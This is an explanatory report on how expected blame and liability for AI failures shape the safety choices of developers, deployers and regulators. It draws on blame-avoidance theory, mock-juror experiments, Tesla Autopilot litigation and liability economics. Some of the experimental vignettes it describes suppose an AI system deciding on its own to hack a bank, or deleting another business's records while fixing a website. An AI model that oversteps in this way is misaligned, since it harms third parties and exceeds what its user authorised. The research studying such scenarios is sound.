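# How expected blame for AI failures shapes the safety behaviour of developers and regulators

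## What is blame avoidance, and who can be blamed when an AI system fails?

Blame avoidance is anything people do to keep blame away from themselves, whether or not it also reduces harm. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, mainly among politicians and officials. A minister who expects a policy to go badly can fix it, or hand it to an independent board so that voters will be angry with the board. Companies that train AI models face a similar choice, as do the organisations that use those models and the regulators that oversee them. Each can reduce the chance of a failure or the chance of being blamed for one.

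### A missed case of sepsis

An invented case helps to distinguish the parties who could be blamed. A hospital's emergency department uses an AI tool to decide which patients see a doctor first. One evening a woman of 61 arrives with sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down the organs within hours. She takes a drug that slows the heart, so her pulse looks normal, and the tool ranks her as low priority. The triage nurse has thirty people waiting and accepts the ranking. The woman collapses four hours later and dies the next day.

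In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello describes a case she uses to teach health staff. A tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it predicts a 25% or higher risk of sepsis. It sends no alert for a patient whose readings were unusual to begin with, and he dies. Mello asks who, if anyone, is responsible. The tool predicted sepsis better than the simple calculator it replaced, so the hospital may have been right to buy it even though it failed this man.

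At least five parties could face blame for the woman's death.

| Party | Its part in the death | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, the company that trained the general AI model inside the tool | Sold the model for medical use | Damages, business customers, investors' confidence |
| The firm that built the tool on that model | Chose the data, tested the tool, set the cut-off for an urgent ranking | Hospital contracts; one large judgment could bankrupt it |
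| The hospital, which is the deployer: the organisation that put the tool to use | Bought the tool, trained the staff, decided how many nurses to roster | Damages, patients, its managers' jobs |
| The nurse | Accepted the ranking | A job and a licence to practise |
| The regulator | Cleared the tool, or left it alone | Seldom money; more often public standing, powers and its leaders' posts |

Regulators may leave an AI tool alone. Many health AI tools fall outside the oversight of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Medical Brief's coverage of an expert report that Mello co-wrote.

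People may also blame the AI system itself. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that an AI system cannot bear responsibility because it lacks the capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair, but that public anger at it can still point towards the people whose decisions failed. Those people mostly work in organisations. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues for looking there because organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it and what evidence to keep.

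### Blame, liability, responsibility, accountability

Blame is the judgement that someone caused or allowed a harm that they could and should have avoided. Anyone can make that judgement, including the woman's daughter, a newspaper or another nurse. Besides the harm itself, the amount of blame a party attracts also depends on how far it contributed, how good its reputation was beforehand, and whether the same thing had happened before (Resodihardjo, 2023, *Blame Games*). A hospital that misses a second septic patient in the same way can expect far more blame than it received for the first.

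Liability, one form of blame, is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. Its two main kinds are negligence, which makes people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, which makes them liable for the harm they caused however careful they were. A firm that tested its triage tool properly would therefore owe the family compensation only under strict liability. American product law is nominally strict, but it is closer to negligence when the complaint concerns a design. Mello and Guha (2024) report in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that most states require the injured party to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. Courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product.

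The word "responsibility" can mean a task assigned to someone beforehand (triage is the nurse's responsibility) or a person's connection to a harm after it happens. Accountability also requires someone to answer to. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) defines it as a combination of responsibility, answerability and somebody's entitlement to the answers. A nurse may have to explain herself to the hospital, and the hospital to a court, while nobody is entitled to question the developer.

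*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, finds that writers often conflate legal liability with clinicians' duties, hospitals' governance and vendors' obligations. Some hospitals have written rules that try to settle who is liable. One in Shenzhen, described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*, makes the algorithm's developers liable for a proven design flaw, insufficient training data, or a known error that they failed to correct after notice. Clinicians keep ultimate responsibility for the final decision, and are liable for the result if they skip the required check or override a correct recommendation. Under those rules, the dead woman's family could hold the nurse liable by showing that she had skipped a check, but would have to prove one of those faults in the software to hold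 its developers liable.

### Why officeholders avoid blame first

The modern study of blame avoidance starts with *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986), which argues that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones. It attributes this to voters' "negativity bias", meaning that voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Suppose voters feel a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. A reform that gives some people 100 units of benefit and takes 60 from others produces a net gain of 40, but voters react as if it were a net loss of 20 (100 minus 120), so a politician who wants to stay in office drops it.

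*Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) separates two psychological claims within that argument. Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Negativity bias, in the narrower sense, means that people pay more attention to bad news than to good. Both apply to the triage tool. Suppose it catches ten cases of sepsis that nurses would have missed, and misses one that a nurse would have caught. The family of the patient it missed hires a lawyer, while the other ten families never learn that the tool helped them.

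Officeholders also have a more practical reason to put avoiding blame first, since they cannot pursue their other goals if they lose their posts. Weaver expects them to keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others, or join whichever side is winning. They may even give up discretion that could have earned them credit. Several European countries, for example, have tied pensions to life expectancy by formula, so that cuts happen without a minister having to announce them. Similarly, a hospital that orders nurses to follow the tool's ranking every time spares them from having to defend their own judgement, but also stops them from using it to save a patient the tool has ranked wrongly.

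### Three strategies in one hospital

In *The Blame Game*, the political scientist Christopher Hood divides blame-avoidance tactics into presentational, agency and policy strategies. Most later writers use this scheme.

Presentational strategies are attempts to influence what people believe about an event. After the woman's death, the hospital's press office might point out that sepsis deaths have fallen since the tool arrived, describe the tool as only an aid, or say nothing and wait for other news. Such statements may be true. In 2023, families of dead patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care that physicians had approved. The company denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision, using the algorithm only as a guide. The case was still open when Killoran and Park described it in April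 2026. The company's account corrects a mistake if it is accurate and moves blame from its software to its reviewers if it is not, but an outsider can't tell which from the statement alone.

Agency strategies change how tasks are divided between people and organisations. ("Agency" here refers to this division, not to government agencies.) For example, the firm's licence might leave every final decision to clinicians, or the hospital might pay a contractor to monitor the tool. When something goes wrong, the hospital can then blame the firm or the nurse, and the nurse can blame whoever decided the staffing. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether shifting blame in this way works.

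Policy strategies change what the organisation does and how it does it. The hospital could stop using the tool for patients on heart drugs, or require a written reason whenever a nurse overrides a ranking. The firm could lower the cut-off so that the tool marks far more patients as urgent, which would protect the firm from being blamed for missing someone. This might save lives, or it might trigger so many alarms that nurses start to ignore them.

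Hood does not treat all blame avoidance as bad. In *Book Review — The Blame Game*, Boerbaitz gives the example of a director who responds to a failure by handing some powers to an advisory board. This may both deflect future blame and improve the organisation, so it can be a mistake to assume the director wanted only one of the two. Boerbaitz also finds a gap in Hood's method. To prove that someone acted to avoid blame, a researcher must either uncover the motive or guess it from the consequences. The motive is hard to uncover because an official who delegates to avoid blame will say, perhaps sincerely, that delegation works better.

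### Before the event and after it

Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, base their theory on the difference between anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before anything has gone wrong, and reactive blame avoidance, which follows an incident. A licence that leaves decisions to clinicians, for example, is anticipatory, and it is useful to the firm only if the firm wrote it before the patient died.

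Their model begins with an event that might cause trouble. With probability $p_{BW}$ it becomes blameworthy, meaning that it reaches the public agenda and attracts blame; otherwise it passes unnoticed. A blameworthy event then ends without consequences for the accused with probability $q_N$, so the chance that the accused suffers is $p_{BW} \times (1 - q_N)$. Anticipatory moves lower $p_{BW}$ and also help to raise $q_N$ later, since an official who has already spread a task among several bodies has more of them to blame. Agency and policy strategies are mostly anticipatory, because a hospital cannot convincingly shift blame by rewriting its contracts the week after a death. Once the story is public, the accused relies on presentation.

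Someone under open attack uses every defence available, while someone preparing for an attack that may never come also has to ration effort and gives up some credit for successes. For example, a hospital that has always insisted that its clinicians make every decision cannot easily boast that its AI saves lives. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect the heaviest preparation in fields where blame is frequent and fierce.

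They acknowledge that this is hard to observe. Successful preparation leaves no scandal to study, and officials can also avoid blame through complicated structures that others built for other reasons, so finding that a structure deflects blame does not show that anyone designed it to. They suggest comparing fields that carry different risks of blame, or working backwards from an arrangement to the decisions that produced it. *On credit and blame* (2017) objects to treating blame solely as officials' self-interested calculation, since officials also need the public to accept their actions as legitimate. Both cautions apply more strongly to AI companies, because outsiders rarely see their internal deliberations.

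### Five steps from failure to penalty

Hinterleitner and Sager's model takes the event as given, so it has no term for the chance that the woman dies. If we add that term and divide the rest more finely than they do, there are five steps between a failure and a penalty.

1. A harm happens. The tool misranks a septic patient and she dies. Testing it on patients who take heart drugs would have made that less likely.
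2. Someone notices. Patients die of sepsis in well-run hospitals too, so her death may pass for bad luck, all the more if the hospital keeps no record of the tool's rankings. Mello points out that few negligent injuries ever become claims.
3. Someone traces the harm to a party. Software makers, data suppliers, the hospital and its clinicians all had a hand in the decision, and Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes how such a crowd obscures causation. Mello and Guha, who studied 51 court decisions on physical injuries from software, found that claims tend to fail when the injured party cannot identify a specific design defect.
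4. An audience judges that party culpable. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 case in their review, screening software classed a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The claim against the physicians could go to trial. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, because its licence gave physicians the final decision and because it was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.
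5. Someone punishes. A court awards damages, a board withdraws a licence, a customer leaves. Insurance softens this, and so does a contract in which another party agrees to pay. For certain medical devices that the FDA has already cleared, a doctrine called preemption blocks injury claims in state courts.

The expected penalty is the product of the five probabilities and the size of the penalty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm's tool has a 20% chance of causing a death each year. If it does, there is a 50% chance that someone notices, then a 40% chance that they trace the death to the firm, a 50% chance that a court finds the firm culpable, and a 50% chance that the firm actually has to pay. The product of the five probabilities is 1%, so with a penalty of $10 million the firm expects to lose $100,000 a year. Halving any one of the probabilities would save the firm $50,000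 a year, but only halving the chance of a death would make patients safer.

Cheap protection at a late step can also remove a firm's financial reason to invest in safety at the start. Suppose better testing would halve the risk of death for $40,000 a year, and a licence clause would halve the chance of a culpable verdict for $5,000. Testing alone would save more than it costs. But once the firm has the clause, its expected loss falls to $50,000, and testing would save only $25,000. A firm that counted only penalties would buy the clause and skip the testing, leaving the yearly risk of a death at 20%.

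Real firms are more complicated than this, and economists have a fuller model of how much care a liable firm will take. The steps also depend on one another. If nobody notices a death, nobody learns from it, so making deaths harder to notice makes later ones more likely. Some contract clauses and warnings do more than protect their author. If the firm states in the tool's manual that heart drugs can make the tool give wrong results, the nurse learns something that could save a life, and the firm gains a defence. The warning also worsens the nurse's own position. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that relying on an officially endorsed tool starts out as reasonable practice, but that the justification weakens if the clinician ignores a limit set in the instructions.

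A deeper difficulty with tracing is that accidents come from combinations of causes and can happen when every component works as specified, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drawing on decades of research into industrial disasters. The woman may have died because a reasonable cut-off, a common drug and a busy evening combined. An audience that wants a culprit will probably find one anyway, and the parties know this when they decide how to protect themselves.

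### From politicians to companies

All of this theory was developed to explain the behaviour of people who answer to voters. Hood does include chief executives, middle managers and front-line staff, but a company answers to different people, so some of Weaver's reasoning changes when applied to it.

Voters can blame a minister without proof, but courts need proof to hold a company liable. Tracing the harm and establishing fault therefore matter more to a company than to a minister, and public mood matters somewhat less. Companies can also use contracts to influence their legal liability years in advance, as HeartWise's licence shows, while politicians have no such contracts with voters.

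Investors judge a company by yet another standard. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The list of risks fills 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Securities law requires such warnings, so they are weak evidence of the company's motives. They will make it harder for shareholders to claim that the company misled them about a danger it had described, but they do nothing for the people whom that danger harms. The filing also warns that extra safety testing could affect Anthropic's competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*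 (2026), which suggests that investors may punish a company for caution as well as for harm.

Customers who blame a firm for a failure can stop using its product. Gizmodo noted that an earlier prospectus covering the chatbot Grok warned of "user or advertiser backlash" over exploitative images. But the customer and the victim are often different people. The woman in the emergency department did not choose the triage tool, and the firm loses business over her death only if hospitals care enough to stop using it.

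Weaver's asymmetry may be reversed for a company's owners. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested and can gain many times that sum, so they have reason to accept risks that a minister would refuse. Employees are closer to the minister's position. The engineer who approved the triage tool gets a modest bonus if it succeeds, but may lose her career if an inquiry finds her signature on the test report. A firm that supplies a thousand hospitals can treat one lawsuit as a business expense, but she cannot. She may therefore spend her time protecting herself from blame, even when her employer would rather she worked on the tool.

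## Whom do people blame when AI is involved in a harm?

To estimate its expected penalty, the firm behind the triage tool in the sepsis case must guess how an audience would divide the blame among the firm, the hospital, the nurse and perhaps the tool itself. Researchers have tested such judgements with invented cases. News reports and a few verdicts give some idea of how people assign blame in real ones.

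### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors in lawsuits over generative AI. Each juror judged two of four cases, and the victim lost $100,000 in each. In one case, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share. In another, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to get feedback, the AI system later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book deal. The company sued had both developed and deployed the system, so the experiment can't show how jurors would split fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

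The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The amount varied, with answers quoted in the paper ranging from 2% to 65% and two other answers giving the AI all the fault. Jurors blamed the AI far more often when the company's product had clearly contributed to the loss. The AI received some fault in 40% of answers about the novel and 37% about the deleted records, compared with 16% and 10% in two cases where nothing tied the company to the harm. Whether a juror thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel made little difference.

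The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. If a company is liable for its AI as an employer is for an employee, the AI's whole share should go to the company. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), jurors moved some of that share to the user, the victim or both. Three jurors had first divided the fault the same way in the case of the novel: 10% to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the company and 15% to the AI. The table shows their second answers, and what the company would owe if each defendant paid only for its own fault.

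| Second answer | Victim | User | Company | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 35% | 55% | $55,000 |
| Juror who scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 41% | 47% | $47,000 |
| Juror who moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 45% | 30% | $30,000 |

The juror in the middle row arguably did nothing odd, since American courts often redistribute a missing party's share among the others in proportion to their own shares. Nguyen and colleagues found shifts away from the company beyond this proportional scaling in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This stricter count is better evidence that jurors were protecting the company, but the looser count also matters because the company pays less in both cases. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without the instruction about legal persons, so some of the shift may just reflect jurors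 changing their minds.

Such a shift can reduce the victim's compensation in two ways. Under the third juror's answer, he could recover at most $75,000, and only $30,000 if the user had no money.

### Liability cliffs

A liability cliff is a percentage of fault at which the money owed changes sharply. Under one common American rule, victims who bear at least half the fault recover nothing. A victim who lost $100,000 would receive $51,000 if the jury put her fault at 49%, and nothing at 50%. Other cliffs increase what a company owes. Suppose the victim is blameless, the user cannot pay, and under state law any defendant with at least 51% of the fault can be made to pay the other defendants' shares. For the same loss, the company would owe $50,000 at 50% fault and the full $100,000 at 51%.

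Jurors who dislike these results could adjust their percentages to avoid them. To test this, the researchers taught some jurors a rule with a cliff, gave them a calculator that showed what each division of fault would cost, and asked them to divide the fault a third time. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the cliff, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) from jurors who had learned rules without one. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect, but when pooled they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the cliff by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

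The few jurors who crossed the threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming without support from the case that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe. Another cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% but repeated the reasons given for 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could let victims collect the full sum from any careless deployer or user without tempting jurors to find fault where there is none. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study never told jurors whether the user could pay. Jurors who don't know that the user has no money have little reason to blame the company just to get the victim paid.

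### What changes when the developer enters the story

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants, completed by March 2026. The experiments used variations on one story in which an AI system steals money from hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on separate scales, so blaming one party more did not require them to blame another less. The first experiment had 50 participants, and each of the others had about 160.

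In that first experiment, a user asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides to hack a bank. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They also rated the AI higher than the user for causing the losses (80 against 42) and for being able to foresee them (68 against 38). The next table gives average blame in later versions of the story.

| What happens | User | AI | Developer |
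|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | not in story |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored a test result | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

People blamed the AI heavily once it chose the method, and letting it choose the goal as well did not increase the blame. They blamed a person even more. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a man to make money and he decided to hack the bank, people gave him a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice.

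The developer's scores are the most useful to a company. In the version in the last row, participants rated the developer 82 as a cause, the AI 73 and the user 38. For foreseeability, they rated the developer 62, the AI 61 and the user 25. But participants were told that the developer had been careless, because its security tests fell short of the technical standard and experts said that proper tests could have anticipated the failure. A story about a careful developer might have produced much lower scores for the developer.

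The other developer had found before release that its system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants scored it higher for foreseeability (81), but did not blame it significantly more or less than the developer that had tested too little. This comparison can't establish that ignoring a danger draws no more blame than failing to look for it, though a developer might read it that way. The stories also differed in their users: one was a criminal, and the other was an ordinary person who left the AI running while he went shopping.

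Mentioning the developer also reduced the ordinary user's average blame from 50 to 36, but did not significantly change the AI's. The user's blame was lower still, at 28, in an experiment that left out the developer but described the AI as a language model plus a separate tool that carried out the model's instructions. The tool scored 79 and the model 70. Many companies sell a model that another firm builds into a product. Based on these results, the firm whose part takes the final action may attract more of the blame, but this is a guess because the story named no firms.

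### After the incident

Most AI incidents never reach a jury. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked at what followed the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harms and near-harms involving AI. In 2023, the database's editors began tagging reports in which a developer or deployer responded. They had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, but only five were official statements from a responsible company. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its release. Another concerned a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy. The companies said they would learn from what had happened, but not what they would do differently.

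Companies more often commented because a journalist or regulator had asked, and many of those comments blamed a supplier or a user. In one incident similar to the invented sepsis case, a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

Incidents were no more likely to draw a response when it was known who was responsible. One known organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents, police and politicians. After fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised,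 the state committed to drafting a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Public debate over deepfakes focused on punishing the people who made the images and paid little attention to the social media companies that let them stay anonymous.

For known companies, the response to a harm seemed to depend on the law and on who the victim was. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents with responses in which a company had harmed users of a system that it both built and ran. In three, the authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. Most of the others ended with an acknowledgement or the temporary removal of a feature. But when Microsoft harmed another organisation, it opened an investigation within a month. Where other businesses had deployed a large technology company's language model, there was no recorded response from the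 developer, which suggests that selling through others may protect developers from having to answer for harms.

These numbers are some evidence of the kinds of response that companies give, but they are too small and too selective to estimate how often companies give each kind. The database depends on English-language news, a few people submit many of the reports, and a company may have replied without anyone adding its reply.

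### A real jury: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured (Insurance Journal, 2026).

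Earlier experiments did not clearly predict how a jury would see such a crash. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed drivers more than their automated cars when both made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more. Critics of automation have often worried that drivers will become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over. They argue that this happened to the safety driver in Uber's fatal test crash.

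In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left most of the fault with McGee. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jurors awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. They added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award beyond the victim's loss as punishment. This was about 82% of the $243 million total. A company that correctly predicted its share of the fault could therefore still have badly underestimated the damages.

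The jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, and Tesla later argued that this was unfair. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the argument and upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million punitive award has no legal basis when the driver was primarily responsible, and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Only the second point directly addresses whether Tesla should be punished, since a jury can think a driver contributed more to a crash and still find that the manufacturer's conduct deserves punishment.

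Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the sums above, that limit would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a page kept by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla in the case.

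### Does blaming the AI let people off?

Many social scientists regard blaming an AI system as scapegoating, in which people shift blame to a less powerful target, which protects the powerful from scrutiny. A hospital can say that the algorithm made the decision, for example, and draw attention away from the managers who bought the system. Killoran and Park accept that this danger is real. One mock juror reasoned this way about the deleted business records, giving the AI 65% of the fault and the company no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

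But Killoran and Park also argue that different complaints about an AI system point to different human failures. If people complain that they don't know how a system works, its designers may have explained it badly. If they complain that they couldn't overrule it, the organisation using it may have given it too much authority. If they condemn the outcome as unethical, someone may have designed or deployed the system in a way that breaks a widely shared norm. In the sepsis case, a nurse who said "the system wouldn't let me move her up the list" would be blaming the software, but her complaint would point an investigator to the hospital's rules.

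This argument depends on somebody investigating. Killoran and Park's opinion article does not test whether organisations learn from such complaints, and the thin responses in the incident database are discouraging. The scapegoating argument also has a gap, because people can blame both the AI and the developer. Participants who read about a careless developer gave the developer 82 for blame and the AI 68. Blame for the AI seems most likely to shield a company when the audience has heard little about what the company did, or when the shares of blame have to add up to 100%, as in a jury's verdict.

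### From invented cases to verdicts

The experiments leave out most of what makes a lawsuit difficult. Carro and Lagnado specified what each party had done so that participants would not dispute the facts. A real victim would first have to find out that the developer had skimped on testing, and then prove it against the developer's lawyers. The high blame scores for developers therefore indicate what may happen after a harm has been traced to a company, but they don't measure how often harms are traced.

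Participants also answered alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and try to persuade one another. Nguyen and colleagues admitted only people with at least a bachelor's degree who had completed 100 or more online studies, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey quit before finishing. Their participants could not award punitive damages, the largest part of the Benavides judgment. Real jurors may also have attitudes that a short story does not bring out. Research on civil juries by Valerie Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of people who said they had been injured.

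Verdicts are also an incomplete guide, because companies can settle the cases that worry them. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported that Tesla settled a suit over another fatal Autopilot crash in September 2026. The driver's Model S had hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a judge had already ruled that the family could pursue a claim that Tesla had misled customers, and the settlement terms are confidential. Even a company as experienced in crash litigation as Tesla can misjudge a jury. Electrek (2026) reported that before the Benavides trial, Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, about a quarter of what the jury then awarded.

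## What should the prospect of liability do to a developer's care, in theory?

Tesla's refusal to settle shows how badly a firm can misjudge its penalty. The standard economic model of liability starts by assuming that a firm knows what each precaution costs, how much it reduces the risk and what a court would make the firm pay. It then predicts how careful the firm will be. No real developer knows all this, but the model helps explain why the threat of liability can produce the right amount of care in some cases and far too little in others.

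### How a liable firm chooses its precautions

The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes a firm that spends $x$ on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, $p(x)$. An accident does harm worth $h$. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

$$x + p(x)h$$

The right amount of care, $x^*$, minimises this total. A firm that spends less fails to prevent some harm that would have cost less to prevent than the damage it does, and a firm that spends more puts more money into the extra care than it saves in harm.

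Under strict liability the firm pays for any harm, so its own expected cost is the same as society's and it chooses $x^*$.

If a court applying a negligence rule requires exactly $x^*$, a firm that meets this standard pays $x^*$ and nothing else, and spending more would give it no further protection. If it spends less, it must also expect to pay for harm, which brings its total cost above $x^*$, so it chooses $x^*$ here too.

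Negligence is harder for courts to apply, because they must work out $x^*$ and find out what the firm actually did. If they make mistakes, a firm may spend too much on care to avoid being wrongly found negligent. Both rules also need adjusting when firms often escape liability. If a firm pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, for instance, Shavell's formula would set damages at four times the harm.

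### A firm that can't pay

A firm can lose only what it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. If the harm from an accident would exceed a firm's assets, the firm's expected cost under strict liability is therefore the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times those assets.

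A footnote in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could do $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows what each would cost society, and what it would cost the developer under strict liability.

| Safety regime | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
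|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime. A developer that could pay the full $200 billion would choose it under strict liability, because its costs would match society's. But the developer with $5 billion chooses the basic regime, because the comprehensive one would cost it another $190 million and reduce its expected loss by only $45 million, even though the switch would spare other people $1.8 billion of expected harm.

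Negligence does better here if courts require the advanced regime. The developer can then avoid all liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million the basic regime would cost it, including expected damages. Shavell's model predicts this advantage because care can free a firm from liability altogether under negligence, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

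By Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence gives the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, although he writes that it gives "a significant rational incentive" to adopt that regime too. Under the basic regime, the developer expects to pay $50 million in damages (1% of $5 billion). Meeting a higher standard could save it at most that amount, and the comprehensive regime costs $190 million more than the basic one. If courts required the comprehensive regime, the developer would do better to buy the basic one and accept being negligent. Raising the legal standard from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one would thus double the risk, from 0.5% to 1%.

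These results depend on the size of the firm. In this example, strict liability leads a developer to adopt the comprehensive regime once it has more than about $37.5 billion to lose. Under negligence, the threshold is $30 billion, if courts require that regime. The leading developers are now worth far more than either sum, so the prospect of liability for a $200 billion catastrophe might give them enough reason to take full care.

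Liability gives a developer too little reason to take care when the possible harm far exceeds what it could pay. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use an AI system to spread a worse virus. Suppose a developer worth $400 billion could spend $2 billion to cut the risk of a $16 trillion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. This would prevent $8 billion of expected harm but reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $200 million, so liability alone would not make the spending worthwhile for the developer.

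Economists disagree about whether negligence produces more care than strict liability when firms can't pay. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that it does if care takes effort, but that strict liability produces more care if care costs money. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care to its victims anyway, so care effectively costs it a little less than the price. He adds that this matters less when accidents are unlikely. In Ramakrishnan's example, this effect changes the developer's costs under strict liability by at most $250,000, too little to affect its choice.

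### Why ruin can encourage risk

Ramakrishnan gives another example in which a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage after the safer release and $5 trillion after the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either catastrophe, so it chooses the more profitable release. This raises the expected harm to other people by $40 billion.

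Liability for negligence gives this developer some reason to choose the safer release. Suppose the developer is worth $900 billion, and the safer release would give it an even chance of persuading a jury that it had taken reasonable care. That chance is worth $4.5 billion to the developer (half of 1% of $900 billion). It would give up to $4.5 billion in profit for safety, but not the $40 billion that the safer release is worth to everyone else.

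A firm already close to ruin may gamble even more readily. For example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might expect to lose a $6 billion lawsuit. If it proceeds cautiously, its shareholders will end up with nothing. A rushed release has a 10% chance of earning $10 billion and a 90% chance of failing and doing $3 billion of harm. Success would leave the shareholders with $9 billion after the lawsuit, and failure would cost them nothing further, so the gamble is worth $900 million to them. When everyone's gains and losses are counted, however, the expected loss is $1.7 billion. Shavell describes a similar problem in banking, where government deposit insurance priced without regard to risk gives banks reason to make risky loans, which is one argument for requiring them to hold capital.

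### Negligence or strict liability?

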